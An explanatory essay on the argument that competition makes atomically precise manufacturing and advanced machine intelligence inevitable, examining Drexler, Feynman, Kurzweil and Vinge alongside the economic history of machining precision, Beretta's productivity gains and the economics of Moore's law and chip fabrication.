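# Economic pressure toward precise manufacturing and machine intelligence, and whether it makes them inevitable

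## What is the claim, and who has made it?

Since the 1980s, some writers have argued that competition between firms and between states pushes technology toward molecular manufacturing and advanced machine intelligence. Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, means building products by guiding molecules so that atoms end up in specified places. Advanced machine intelligence, or AI, means computer systems that do work which would otherwise need human thought. These writers often add that progress toward either technology makes the other easier to reach, and several conclude that one or both are inevitable, though they don't all mean the same thing by "inevitable".

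### Two ways of handling atoms

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler divided all technology into two styles in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Bulk technology handles atoms in enormous numbers at once. A prehistoric toolmaker knocked flakes of billions of trillions of atoms off a flint, and by Drexler's account a chip factory does much the same when it projects patterns of light onto silicon. Each transistor of the mid-1980s still held trillions of atoms, and nobody chose where each one went. Molecular technology would handle atoms and molecules individually, under control. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, drew the same distinction a decade later in MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997). He wrote that casting, milling and grinding move atoms in "great thundering statistical herds", whereas molecular manufacturing would set each atom in place like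 a Lego block.

Drexler used the word "assembler" for a molecular device that would follow a program to hold a workpiece, bring reactive molecules to the right spot on it, and bond them on a few atoms at a time. Since an assembler could build almost anything a designer could specify, it could build more assemblers, which is the basis for the promise that its products would be cheap. Merkle compared this to a potato, which contains tens of thousands of genes and proteins and much intricate machinery, yet sells for less than a dollar a pound because a potato can make more potatoes with soil, water and sunlight.

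Drexler also took his evidence that such machines can exist from cells. The ribosome, a molecular machine inside every living cell, links amino acids into a protein in the order specified by a strand of RNA. An assembler would be something like a ribosome that could use many more kinds of parts and attach them anywhere, not only at the end of a chain. Whether anyone can build one is a separate dispute.

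### Feynman's lecture

The idea is older than Drexler's book. On 29 December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk to the American Physical Society at Caltech, which the institute's magazine printed the following February as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). Feynman wanted to know how small an object people could make, and one of his suggestions was a chain of mechanical hands. An operator would use a pair of quarter-scale hands to build tools and another pair of hands at a quarter of that scale, and so on down. Errors would make the scheme fail unless the builders improved the accuracy of their equipment at every stage.

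His example of a shrunken car shows what "accuracy" means here. The full-size engine might need parts that are within 4/10,000 of an inch, about ten micrometres, of their intended size. This permitted error is called the tolerance. Shrinking everything 4,000 times makes the car about a millimetre across and the tolerance about ten atoms. Relative precision, the error as a share of the part's size, stays the same, but absolute precision, the error in metres, has to improve 4,000-fold.

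At the atomic scale, the difficulty partly goes away. A stack of atoms can be 100 or 101 atoms high but nothing in between, so two machines meant to be 100 atoms high will have exactly the same height if the maker gets each one right to within half of one percent. Drexler later used the same fact to argue that molecular machinery should be easier to foresee than steel machinery was in Leonardo da Vinci's day, because atoms come "prefabricated and perfectly standardized".

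Feynman also argued that computers would need smaller components to become more intelligent. Computers in 1959 filled rooms. He thought that with millions of times as many elements, they could make judgments and choose their own methods of calculation. He attributed people's ability to recognise faces, which computers lacked, to the brain's huge number of tiny elements. But a machine that complex, built from the components of the day, might be the size of the Pentagon. There might not be enough germanium in the world for its transistors, and signals limited to the speed of light would take too long to cross it.

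Near the end of the talk, Feynman called the ability to see and work at the atomic level "a development which I think cannot be avoided", a line Drexler later quoted. In context, the remark is vaguer than a forecast of assemblers. Feynman was discussing how better instruments would help chemistry and biology, and he half-joked that by the time physicists could put molecules together atom by atom, chemists would already know how to make anything and the physicists' method would be useless. He did not base the prediction on markets, and the argument from competition is Drexler's. When Feynman asked who would do the work and why, he mentioned some economic applications, then said the reason might be just for fun. He proposed contests between laboratories and between high schools, and said he intended to offer two prizes of $1,000.

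### Drexler's race

Drexler's first chapter describes a route to assemblers. Biochemists learn to design proteins that fold predictably, use those proteins as machine parts, and then use the protein machines to build other machines, including assemblers, from tougher materials. Each step pays before anyone takes the next one, so nobody along the route has to be aiming at an assembler. Eli Lilly was already selling human insulin made by engineered bacteria. New enzymes would run dirty, expensive chemical processes more cheaply. A protein machine that laid down carbon atoms in layers could make diamond fibre more than fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium. Aerospace companies would want it by the ton, which was one reason he expected military competition to help.

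For this reason he thought the arrival of assemblers "almost inevitable", though he said worldwide destruction or worldwide controls could prevent it. He expected molecular technology to sweep the world ten to fifty years after he wrote, which means by 2036 at the latest.

In the third chapter, Drexler generalized the argument. He wrote that anyone looking ahead should ask what is possible, what is achievable and what is desirable. Physical law determines what is possible. Competitive pressure does much to determine what is achievable, because those who adopt a better technique gain and rivals who do not lose. He treated this as a kind of natural selection in which techniques vary, people copy the ones that work better, and hardware moves over time toward the limits set by physics. He also argued that competition ensures at least some progress, since advances that improve life or add to military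 power "will be virtually unstoppable".

He therefore described a race toward those limits, in which an observer can know the finish line without knowing the runners' routes or speeds. He took the uncertainty about routes and speeds seriously. The space shuttle was plainly possible, yet forecasters were wrong about its first launch by several years and about its cost by billions of dollars. In the mid-1950s physicists could see that the principles of semiconductors allowed microcircuits, but no one could have foreseen the masks, resists and etching steps that manufacturers would use. Biochemists learned to make DNA by special chemical tricks, without waiting for the atom-placing machines that Feynman had imagined.

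Drexler's favourable precedent is Leonardo, who drew workable ball bearings about three hundred years before they came into use. Nobody could make the parts yet, but geometry and the laws of leverage were enough to show that the design was sound. Leonardo's flying machines could never have worked, because he had no science of aerodynamics to check them against. Drexler put molecular machines in the same class as the bearings because, he argued, the relevant physics and chemistry were already known.

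An engineer can use physical law to work out which machines could exist, but Drexler insisted that such a projection is not a prediction. To conclude that the machines will exist, he also has to assume that competitors will keep advancing, and in the right direction. A reader can accept all of his chemistry and still doubt that assumption. Physical law also permits a vast number of machines that nobody will ever want, so his conclusion can cover only the limits that somebody gains by reaching.

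His question about what is desirable leaves much for people to decide. He warned that some dangerous technologies cannot be contained once they are released, so survival depends on speeding up some developments and slowing others.

### The argument as five premises

Drexler and later writers present the argument in different ways, but its parts fit together as follows.

1. Buyers reward precision. A producer with finer control over matter gets products that customers or armies will pay more for, or costs that rivals cannot match.
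2. Buyers reward machine intelligence, for the same kinds of reason.
3. Each makes the other cheaper. Finer manufacturing gives better computers, and better computers help people design and run finer manufacturing.
4. Those who hold back lose. Firms that decline to adopt the better technique lose business, and states that decline lose wealth or security.
5. Physics permits both ends.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the most concrete example of premise 2, from his experience as an inventor selling speech-recognition software. Each slightly more intelligent version raised sales. The previous version would sell for perhaps a quarter of the current price, and his company could not give away the one before that. The three main surviving competitors stayed close to one another in quality, while others that fell behind went out of business. He generalised from cases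 like this that economic need is the main force behind technology, and that human-level machines will come out of "millions of small advances", each commercially justified.

Premise 3 describes a feedback loop, in which progress in one technology speeds progress in another, which in turn speeds the first. Drexler described both halves of the loop. He wrote that computer-aided design would speed the development of assemblers, and that assemblers would build tiny, fast computers. Merkle thought that lithography, the printing of circuits with light, was nearing fundamental limits, so chipmakers would need molecular manufacturing by about 2010 or 2020 if computers were to keep improving at the usual rate.

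The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) gave the sharpest statement of premise 4 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a great economic, military, "even artistic" advantage that a law or custom against it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Kurzweil called giving up technological advance "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations.

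For the argument to work, premise 1 has to hold at every step, because a long stretch of costly work with nothing to sell would interrupt the immediate rewards that Drexler relied on. Without premise 3, the argument splits into one about manufacturing and another about AI, and either could succeed while the other fails.

### Two meanings of convergence

Writers in this area also speak of technological convergence, and the phrase has two senses that are easy to run together.

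In innovation research, "convergence" means that industries with unrelated products come to rely on the same techniques. The usage goes back to the economic historian Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*. He noted that the earliest bicycles in both England and the United States were made in sewing-machine plants. Turret lathes that toolmakers had developed for shaping bicycle wheel hubs were later used to machine locomotive crankpins. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, extended the analysis to computing and communications. Sick and Bröring (2022), in *Exploring the research landscape of convergence from a TIM perspective*, reviewed 120 articles and used the term more broadly, for a sequence in which scientific fields draw together, then technologies, then markets and finally industries.

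The other sense is that different paths of development lead to the same technologies. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) relies on this sense. It cites Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. It also cites the Aztecs, who had irrigation, currency and a tax bureaucracy when the Spanish arrived, after more than 10,000 years of separate development.

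The two senses need separate evidence. If many industries share a pool of techniques, toolmakers who improve precision for one customer will soon sell the improvement to the rest. That supports premise 1, but it doesn't show that a society starting afresh would build the same machines. Parallel invention bears on that question, but it cannot show that anyone will pay for more precision.

### How strong is the conclusion?

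The weakest conclusion from the premises is that competition creates a tendency toward finer control of matter and more capable machines, which other forces may outweigh. A stronger conclusion is that people will eventually achieve both unless something very large stops them, though the route and timing are open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a claim of this kind in his technological completion conjecture, which is that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide if research does not effectively cease. An even stronger conclusion is that technology follows a fixed course that no choice can alter. This is a strict form of technological determinism, the view that physics and competition largely settle the course of technology whatever people decide.

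Different facts would count against each of these claims. A tendency is consistent with any number of abandoned projects. Eventual attainment is hard to refute by waiting, because unless its defenders have named a date, they can always reply that the time has not come. The fixed course is much easier to refute. It leaves little room for path dependence, the way early choices, even accidental ones, make some later technologies cheaper to develop than others. One lucrative technology that people refused for good would also count against it.

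Merkle is the most cautious of the group. Although he estimated a date of 2010 or 2020, he rejected the idea that nanotechnology would arrive on a fixed schedule whatever people did. He argued that molecular manufacturing would take coordinated work by many people over many years, as the Moon landing had, and would take much longer if people ignored it. His position falls somewhere between claiming a tendency and claiming eventual attainment.

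Drexler holds to eventual attainment, with his two exceptions stated.

Vinge makes the same claim about machine intelligence rather than manufacturing, and leaves less room for exceptions. By "Singularity" he means the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway change he expected to follow. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might prove impossible, but wrote that if it can happen, "it will", even if every government in the world is in deadly fear of it. He thought people could still choose the initial conditions, which might make the outcome less hostile.

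Kurzweil goes further and makes the claim about both technologies. He called nanotechnology "the inevitable end result" of the trend toward miniaturization, and thought that stopping the progress of intelligent machines would mean repealing capitalism. He also believed he could predict the pace from exponential curves, which Drexler had said nobody could do. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human being can and 2045 for the Singularity, by which he means a merger of human and machine intelligence. Still, he supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a ban on machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment, so his is not quite the strongest version of the claim.

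Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue that, to a first approximation, physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future. Whatever humanity chooses now, they write, it will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and bans and barriers can only delay the result. Their essay is about AI that replaces human labour and does not cover molecular manufacturing. It ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs speeding up the development they consider inevitable. Drexler's doubts about predicting the path do not strictly contradict their view, since a course could be fixed without being foreseeable. His hope of getting the safeguards built before the dangerous machines does contradict it.

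## Why do manufacturers pay for precision?

The argument's first premise is that buyers reward precision. They want a pump that doesn't leak or a cheap rifle that shoots straight, though few ask for precision by name. Manufacturers pay for closer tolerances when these help them make such products. How much precision they pay for therefore depends on how much each improvement costs and how much it saves or adds to sales.

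### From filing to interchangeable parts

Bohn and Jaikumar (2005), in *From Filing and Fitting to Flexible Manufacturing*, illustrate the basic problem with the example of a peg that has to turn in a hole. If the peg is too thick it won't go in, and if it is too thin the parts rattle. The designer therefore sets a target diameter for each part and a tolerance around it.

Suppose the holes come out between 10.00 and 10.02 millimetres wide and the pegs between 9.96 and 9.98. The gap is always between 0.02 and 0.06 millimetres, so any peg will turn in any hole. If the workshop can only make the same parts to within a tenth of a millimetre of their target sizes, some pegs won't enter their holes and others will have a gap of more than 0.2 millimetres. Somebody then has to search for pairs that fit, or file the parts until they do.

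For about three hundred years, gunsmiths in Gardone, in northern Italy, filed parts to shape. An early version of Jaikumar's study, in the proceedings *Trends and Impacts of Computer Integrated Manufacturing* (edited by Ranta, 1989), describes their shops. The main tools were hammers, chisels and files, and the only measuring devices were calipers and wooden rules. A craftsman forged each piece by hand, compared it with the shop's model, filed it to shape, fitted it to its neighbours and then hardened it. Most of the labour went into filing and fitting.

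Closer tolerances remove that labour. Once any peg fits any hole, the parts are interchangeable, and an unskilled worker can assemble them. Checking parts also gets easier. Nineteenth-century American gunmakers used go/no-go gauges, pairs of fixed shapes, one that must fit the part and one that must not. Their tolerances were not very fine by later standards. *From Art to Science in Manufacturing* (Bohn, 2005) quotes a description of the system in which its accuracy might be a thirty-second or a sixty-fourth of an inch (the latter is about 0.4 millimetres).

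Precision also saves money by reducing inspection, scrap, rework and assembly effort. Soons and Yaniv (1995) list these among its benefits in *Precision in Machining*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and note that automation and miniaturization depend on precision. Bohn and Jaikumar add faster production to these benefits. Since the steam engine, factories have been able to apply more force by building bigger machines, but without better control a bigger machine only makes defective parts faster.

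The kind of error a machine makes also matters. If a lathe cuts every peg slightly too thick by the same amount, it needs only an adjustment. No single adjustment will correct pegs that vary from one to the next, so manufacturers that produce large quantities care most about reducing this variation.

### Watt's cylinder

Precision can make new products possible, as well as making existing ones cheaper. The best-known case is James Watt's steam engine, whose story Roe (1916) tells from the toolmakers' side in *English and American Tool Builders*. Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, thought of a separate condenser in 1765, and his small model worked fairly well. But neither he nor the workmen around him could bore a cylinder six inches across and two feet long well enough for a bigger engine. He spent about ten years trying to build one at full size.

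James Watt's main trouble with his steam engine was the gap around the piston. He stuffed it with cork, oiled rags, old hats and paper, but steam still leaked out. One 18-inch cylinder was three-eighths of an inch wider in one direction than in the other, an error of about 2 percent. The engineer John Smeaton told the Society of Engineers that neither the tools nor the workmen existed to make such a complex machine precisely enough.

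Smeaton had designed a boring machine himself, for the Carron ironworks in 1769. Its cutting head sat on the end of a long, thin bar. That end had no fixed support and rested on the rough surface of the casting, so the cutter tended to follow the errors it was supposed to remove. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson used a heavier bar that ran right through the cylinder and was supported at both ends, so the accuracy of the bore now depended on how straight the bar was.

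Two years later Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, wrote that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson was nowhere off by the thickness of an old shilling. If that shilling was about a twentieth of an inch thick, the error was around one part in a thousand, about a twentieth of the relative error in Watt's 18-inch cylinder. Roe credits Wilkinson's mill with making the engine a commercial success. *Cast iron boring bar and boring head*, a Science Museum Group catalogue entry on a bar allegedly from Wilkinson's works, says that Boulton and Watt's enterprise would have been in doubt without it.

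The extra precision took a lot of machine time. Grace's Guide's *Early Boring Mills* records that when Boulton and Watt installed their own large boring mill at Soho, its first job in October 1799 was a 64-inch cylinder, which took 27.5 days. They were willing to spend most of a month on one cylinder because an engine with a leaking cylinder was worth very little. Makers of the older Newcomen engines had demanded less precision, and some had workmen finish the inside of the cylinder by hand instead of boring it.

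So Watt's design created a demand for precision that had hardly existed before. His engine also needed something to keep the end of the piston rod moving in a straight line, but nobody had a planing machine that could cut accurate guides for it. In 1785 Watt invented the parallel motion, a linkage of rods that made the guides unnecessary. Planing machines arrived about thirty years later. An engineer who cannot buy precision can sometimes design around the need for it, so a demand for engines is weaker evidence that somebody must build a particular tool.

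### Six systems at Beretta

Bohn and Jaikumar's history of Beretta, the Gardone gunmaker, is the best source of figures over a longer period. The same family has controlled the firm since 1492, and its product has hardly changed in principle. A gun is still a metal tube from which an explosion drives a projectile, so changes in manufacturing are easier to see than they would be at a firm that moved from sewing machines to cars.

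Ramchandran Jaikumar, who did the original research in the 1980s, divided the period after 1800 into six systems of manufacture. The English System brought general-purpose machine tools, micrometers and engineering drawings. The American System used special-purpose machines and gauges to make interchangeable parts. Under the Taylor System, managers with stopwatches prescribed how each worker should do each task. Statistical process control meant plotting measurements on charts to catch a process before it drifted too far. With numerical control, coded instructions guided the cutting tool. In computer-integrated manufacturing, computers coordinated the whole plant.

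| System | First introduced | Reached Beretta | Productivity gain over previous system | Rework as a share of all work | Number of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1800 | 1810 | 4 times | 0.8 | Unlimited |
| American | 1830 | 1860 | 3 times | 0.5 | 3 |
| Taylor | 1900 | 1928 | 3 times | 0.25 | 10 |
| Statistical process control | 1930 | 1950 | 1.5 times | 0.08 | 15 |
| Numerical control | 1960 | 1976 | 3 times | 0.02 | 100 |
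| Computer-integrated | about 1985 | 1987 | 3 times | 0.005 | Unlimited |

Multiplying the six gains gives 486, which matches Bohn and Jaikumar's statement that output per worker rose about 500-fold. Rework fell from 80% of all work to 0.5%.

The fall in rework directly explains only part of the rise in output. When rework takes up 80 percent of the work, only 20 percent goes into making parts for the first time. Cutting rework to 50 percent raises that share to 50 percent, so the same labour makes 2.5 times as much. Cutting rework from 2 percent to 0.5 percent raises output by only about 1.5 percent. From the English System to 1987, the disappearance of rework directly accounts for a factor of about five, out of a total gain of about 120.

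The rest came from elsewhere. Better control may have made much of it possible, since a machine that keeps making bad parts can't be left unattended. Bohn and Jaikumar think it did, and they put the control of variation at the centre of all six changes. But the machines, the organization and the nature of the work changed together each time, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. By 1987 Beretta had little left to save directly by reducing errors further, but its new equipment let it make an unlimited range of products with a minimum workforce of 30 people, compared with 300 under the Taylor System.

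The dates are relevant to the fourth premise, that those who hold back lose. Bohn and Jaikumar describe Beretta as quick to adopt each innovation, but by their dates the American System reached it 30 years after its introduction, the Taylor System after 28 years and statistical process control after 20. Beretta survived these delays, so whatever pressure it was under, it could wait 20 to 30 years to adopt a new system. The gains also came in bursts. Each new system took about ten years to absorb, and very little improved between one and the next.

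This one firm's history shows that large gains from control were available in metalworking, and that a firm could collect them repeatedly over nearly two centuries. Because the firm survived, its history cannot show what happened to gunmakers who refused such control. It also provides little evidence about the finest work, since Bohn notes that firearms have not been a leading-edge industry since the middle of the nineteenth century. The table records rework rather than tolerances, so it does not show how much finer the parts became.

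Some of the figures are also rough. In the early version of the study, Jaikumar admitted that Beretta's records for the Taylor period were sketchy. The same version gives a tenfold rise in productivity over fifteen years, which is hard to reconcile with the threefold gain in the table unless the two figures measure different things.

### How toolmakers spread precision

All six changes at Beretta began with technology from outside the firm. To adopt the American System, Beretta hired the toolmaker Pratt and Whitney to build a complete factory in Gardone, Italy. It could do this because a separate industry had grown up to sell machine tools. Rosenberg studied the rise of that industry in his work on convergence.

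Makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles could share techniques because all three products need hard metal parts cut to closely matching shapes. But before about 1840, American machinery makers could not specialise much because transport was expensive. They made many kinds of machine for nearby customers. The Lowell Machine Shop, for example, built locomotives as well as textile machinery. Railways then lowered freight costs, so firms that made a narrow range of machines could find enough buyers further away.

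Manufacturers took many of their techniques from gunmaking. The Harpers Ferry armoury was shaping metal between dies by 1827, and sewing-machine makers had adopted the method by 1856. Thomas Blanchard's lathe for carving gunstocks could also carve the wooden forms on which shoemakers build shoes. By 1880 milling machines, which cut metal with a rotating toothed wheel, made up 25 to 30 percent of the machines in some arms factories. Brown & Sharpe, which made sewing machines, began selling automatic gear cutters in 1877.

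Bicycles then required greater precision because they used ball bearings. A ball bearing works well only if its balls are almost perfectly round and the same size, and the hardened rings they run in must be equally exact. Only grinding could finish such hard parts precisely enough, so demand for bearings created demand for better grinding machines. After 1900 carmakers became the toolmakers' largest customers, buying 25 to 30 percent of their output.

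Bohn explains that the toolmakers could be separate firms from their customers because the two needed different knowledge. The designer of a milling machine has to know how to make a cutter follow an exact path, but not what part the customer will cut with it. The customer has to know how to set the machine up, but can ignore most of its inner workings. When the knowledge is harder to separate, one industry's improvement is much harder to sell to another.

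This makes a good case that precision can become cheaper for everyone once somebody has paid for it, but the techniques did not spread automatically. Roe describes machinery at Portsmouth that was making interchangeable pulley blocks for ships shortly after 1800. It ran for two generations with little or no influence on the rest of British manufacturing, even though the technique was profitable and easy to see. In 1855 Britain imported gunmaking machinery from the United States to get what people by then called the American system.

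Governments were also among the most important early customers. Harpers Ferry was a federal armoury, and the English System came to Gardone after Napoleon's conquest, when the state set up an arms factory nearby. Drexler's account includes military advantage as a competitive reward, so it fits these cases better than an account that relies on consumers alone.

Bresnahan found that in computing, Rosenberg's account works quite well where the main customer is a technologist, because the buyer and seller can treat the problem as purely technical. It fails in the commercial parts of the industry, where computing has created most of its value. Bresnahan gave a reason for this in an earlier paper on information technology. A new computer system doesn't directly improve the business that buys it. The users have to invent valuable uses for it, and often have to reorganize their work.

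Rosenberg's mechanism supports the first premise, about precision, more strongly than the second, about machine intelligence. A bicycle maker could use a better grinder on the same bearings as before, but an insurance company may have to change its forms, departments and staff's jobs before it benefits much from a faster computer. A rival can't order those changes from the computer's supplier.

### How much precision is worth buying?

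A small model shows why cheaper precision doesn't lead manufacturers straight to the finest tolerance they can achieve. Let t be the tolerance in micrometres, and let the cost of making one part to that tolerance be b/t, so that halving the tolerance doubles the cost. Let the loss from inaccuracy be kt². This loss includes scrap, rework and whatever customers knock off the price because the product works less well. The total for each part is

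C(t) = b/t + kt²

A manufacturer wants the tolerance that makes this total smallest. The slope of the curve is −b/t² + 2kt, which is zero when t³ = b/2k. The best tolerance is therefore

t = (b/2k)^(1/3)

If b = 20 and k = 0.01, with costs in dollars, the cheapest tolerance is 10 micrometres. Machining then costs $2 and inaccuracy costs $1, for a total of $3. Tightening the tolerance to 5 micrometres would raise the total to $4.25, and loosening it to 20 micrometres would raise it to $5.

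Suppose a better machine cuts b eightfold, to 2.5. The best tolerance varies with the cube root of b, so it only halves, to 5 micrometres, while the total cost falls to 75 cents. Much of the manufacturer's benefit is lower cost, and only some is finer parts. Making the best tolerance ten times finer would require b to fall a thousandfold.

The inventor's reward also shrinks. The first eightfold cut in b saves $2.25 per part, the second saves 56 cents, and the third saves 14 cents. If each cut takes as much research as the last, eventually nobody will pay for the next one unless the cheaper part sells in much larger numbers.

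The model's machining cost, b/t, may rise too slowly as tolerances tighten. Soons and Yaniv report a common belief that the cost rises almost exponentially. Even if it rose only as 1/t², b would have to fall sixteenfold to halve the best tolerance. They also give the opposite view, from Bryan, a leading advocate of precision, who identified 19 areas in which closer tolerances bring significant economic benefits. He counted savings across the whole enterprise, not only at the machine. In the model those savings belong in k, and a manufacturer who overlooks them will choose too loose a tolerance. Correcting the mistake tightens the tolerance once but doesn't create a lasting trend.

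The loss term, kt², favors precision because it never quite reaches zero, so more precision always brings some gain. Real products often have a point beyond which more precision gains the user nothing. If a rifle already shoots more accurately than its owner can aim, he has no reason to pay for a better barrel, however cheap it becomes.

Demand for precision rises mainly when someone finds a product in which small errors do more harm. This raises k in the model, and an eightfold rise in k halves the best tolerance, as does an eightfold fall in b. Watt's engine raised the demand for precise cylinders, and the bicycle did the same for bearings.

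Feynman's shrunken car, with its 4,000-fold finer tolerances, shows how much demand for precision depends on such products. If k stayed the same, b would have to fall 64-billion-fold before anyone would choose those tolerances. If the loss depended on relative error instead, k would rise 16-million-fold, and b would have to fall only 4,000-fold. But that assumes a customer would lose as much money on a defective millimetre-long car as on a defective full-size one. Without such customers, market demand for precision would stop far short of the atomic scale. In recent decades, chipmakers have come closest to being such customers.

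## How fine has manufacturing become, and what does further precision cost?

In 1983 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi published a chart of the accuracy machining had achieved over the years, with curves extending into the future. *Where Are You on Taniguchi’s Chart?* (Production Machining, 2009) describes the three curves. "Normal" machining covers ordinary lathes, mills and grinders. "Precision" machining covers tools such as jig borers and diamond lathes. "Ultraprecision" machining covers the finest grinding and polishing, along with processes that use beams of atoms or ions, or deposit material molecule by molecule. The scale runs from 100 micrometres down to 0.3 nanometres, where a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre. Neighbouring atoms in a solid are usually 0.2 to 0.3 nanometres apart, so the bottom of the chart is roughly the size of one atom.

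Taniguchi's curves projected that by 2020 normal machining would reach 0.1 micrometres, precision machining just under a nanometre, and ultraprecision machining 0.3 nanometres. In 2009 a magazine columnist put normal machining at slightly better than one micrometre and thought the trade was still some way short of the projection.

In *Digital atomic scale fabrication an inverse Moore's Law*, Randall, Owen and colleagues (2018) used only the ultraprecision data and found that precision had improved about 100,000-fold in a century, or tenfold every 20 years on average. They also judged the forecast remarkably accurate, since manufacturers did reach atomic accuracy in the 2010s, "at least in terms of thin film deposition". That is a large qualification, because depositing a film to within an atom of the intended thickness controls only one of three dimensions.

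The chart records the best precision anyone could achieve, and the techniques change from cutting to polishing to ion beams. This is consistent with a steady pressure toward precision that outlasts any one product, but the chart can't show how much of that precision customers were buying.

The curve also can't continue indefinitely. Another 100,000-fold improvement from 0.3 nanometres would reduce the error to about the width of a small atomic nucleus, but parts are made of whole atoms. As with Feynman's stack of 100 or 101 atoms, once the count is right there is no smaller error to remove. Manufacturers can still work on getting the count right in all three dimensions, over larger objects and at a price somebody will pay, but Taniguchi's chart doesn't show progress on any of these.

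### Moore's law began as a claim about cost

Chipmakers have done the most to push manufacturing toward this limit. Their progress is known as Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.

Moore's law originally described the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted five values of this number for the years 1959 to 1964 and drew a line through them. *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) explains that most of the cost was in the packaging, so putting more components in each package made each component cheaper, until the chips became so large that too many were defective. Moore expected the lowest-cost number of components to double every year and reach 65,000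 by 1975.

He did not think this would take finer manufacturing, and stressed that existing techniques were good enough. The chips he imagined for 1975 would have been about as big as a snack-sized pizza, in Flamm's comparison.

In 1975 Moore broke down the growth in the number of components per chip, which had risen about 65,000-fold since 1960. Finer features, which let components be packed more densely, accounted for a factor of 32, and bigger chips for a factor of 20. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in designing circuits and devices. Finer features had therefore supplied 5 of the 16 doublings. He thought the gains from cleverness were running out, so he cut his forecast to a doubling every two years.

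Finer features mattered more afterwards, and Flamm shows how they lowered prices:

cost per component = (processing cost per cm² × chip area in cm²) / components per chip

For decades, each new generation of equipment shrank the smallest feature by about 30 percent, which roughly halved the area of a component (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). If the cost of processing a square centimetre of good silicon stays the same, the cost of a component also halves. With a new generation every three years, that is a fall of 21 percent a year.

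Memory chip prices fell by about 30 percent a year between 1974 and 1995, faster than finer features alone would predict. Flamm attributes the difference mainly to design, because engineers had begun to build memory cells upward as well as outward, which meant that chip area grew by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2. The prediction assumes that the cost of processing a square centimetre stays roughly constant. If that cost doubled each time the area per component halved, smaller components would be no cheaper.

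### Who set the pace?

Flamm wrote that there was "nothing inevitable about Moore's Law" and called it a self-reinforcing expectation. Chipmakers planned around its timetable because they believed their competitors would. A firm might have earned more on a slower schedule if everyone else had slowed down too.

In the 1990s the American industry turned this expectation into a written plan. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* describes how about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas in November 1992 to plan what chipmaking would need over the next 15 years. They set a target for the cost of processing a square centimetre and allotted 35 percent of it to lithography, which prints the circuits. When almost 300 people met to update the plan in 1994, many experts doubted that Moore's law could last another 15 years. But they could not agree on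 how it would slow down, so the organisers assumed that it would continue.

New chip generations had been arriving every three years, and the 1994 plan kept that interval. But the next generation came a year early, and the 1997 plan called for the following one two years later. In 1999 the planners proposed returning to three years, but chipmakers ignored the proposal.

Flamm thought it might be impossible to say how much the planning contributed, because Korean and Taiwanese firms were becoming serious competitors at the same time. Government also played a part. The Defense Department paid half the cost of SEMATECH, the consortium at the centre of the planning, and a 1984 law partially exempted such consortia from antitrust rules.

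IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* contrasts two views of the law. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks it is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian David Brock thinks it resembles an act of Congress, in that the industry's leading institutions agreed to uphold it because it helped them coordinate.

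Brock has the stronger argument about pace. If the timetable had depended only on silicon, it would not have shortened from three years to two during a decade of new rivals and joint planning. Progress was also never quite as regular as its reputation, as Mollick (2006) points out. The doubling time went from 12 months to 24, and then to 18 in popular use. Still, no committee could have scheduled shrinkage that the materials did not allow. The history supports a weaker version of Kelly's view, in which physics allowed the shrinkage and people decided its pace.

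### The rising price of each step

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a reply to their work, uses a figure of 25 times and objects to the word "harder". Chips had gone through about 25 doublings by then, and the latest added tens of millions of times as much density as the first, so there is little reason to expect it to take the same number of people.

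The objection to the paper's title is fair, but a chipmaker has to pay the researchers either way. If the 18- to 25-fold rise was spread evenly over 25 doublings, each doubling took 12 to 14 percent more researchers than the one before. Chipmakers could afford this because their market grew even faster. By Flamm's figures, semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.09 percent of American GDP in 1965 to 0.77 percent in 1997.

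Factories have become more expensive too. Zhuo and Tiew report in *Industrial Policy and High-Tech Manufacturing* that a leading-edge plant cost under $1 billion until the end of the 1990s, about $5 billion by the 2010s, and more than $10 billion in this decade. A white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics gives a range of $10 billion to $20 billion.

People in the industry often cite "Rock's law", which ICLE's *Report Shows Traditional Competition Metrics Misguided for Semiconductor Industry* states as a doubling of factory costs every four years. That looks too steep, because a factory that cost $1 billion in 2000 would have cost $90 billion by 2026. Zhuo and Tiew's figures, combined with ICLE's upper estimate, suggest a doubling every six to eight years. An expensive factory can still make inexpensive chips if it makes enough of them, but few companies can sell that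 many.

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, and projects a reduced image of the pattern onto the silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies them. According to TechInsights, the price of a lithography machine has doubled with each new technology since the 1980s. An EUV machine costs around $200 million, about twice as much as the kind it replaced, and the newest version costs over $400 million.

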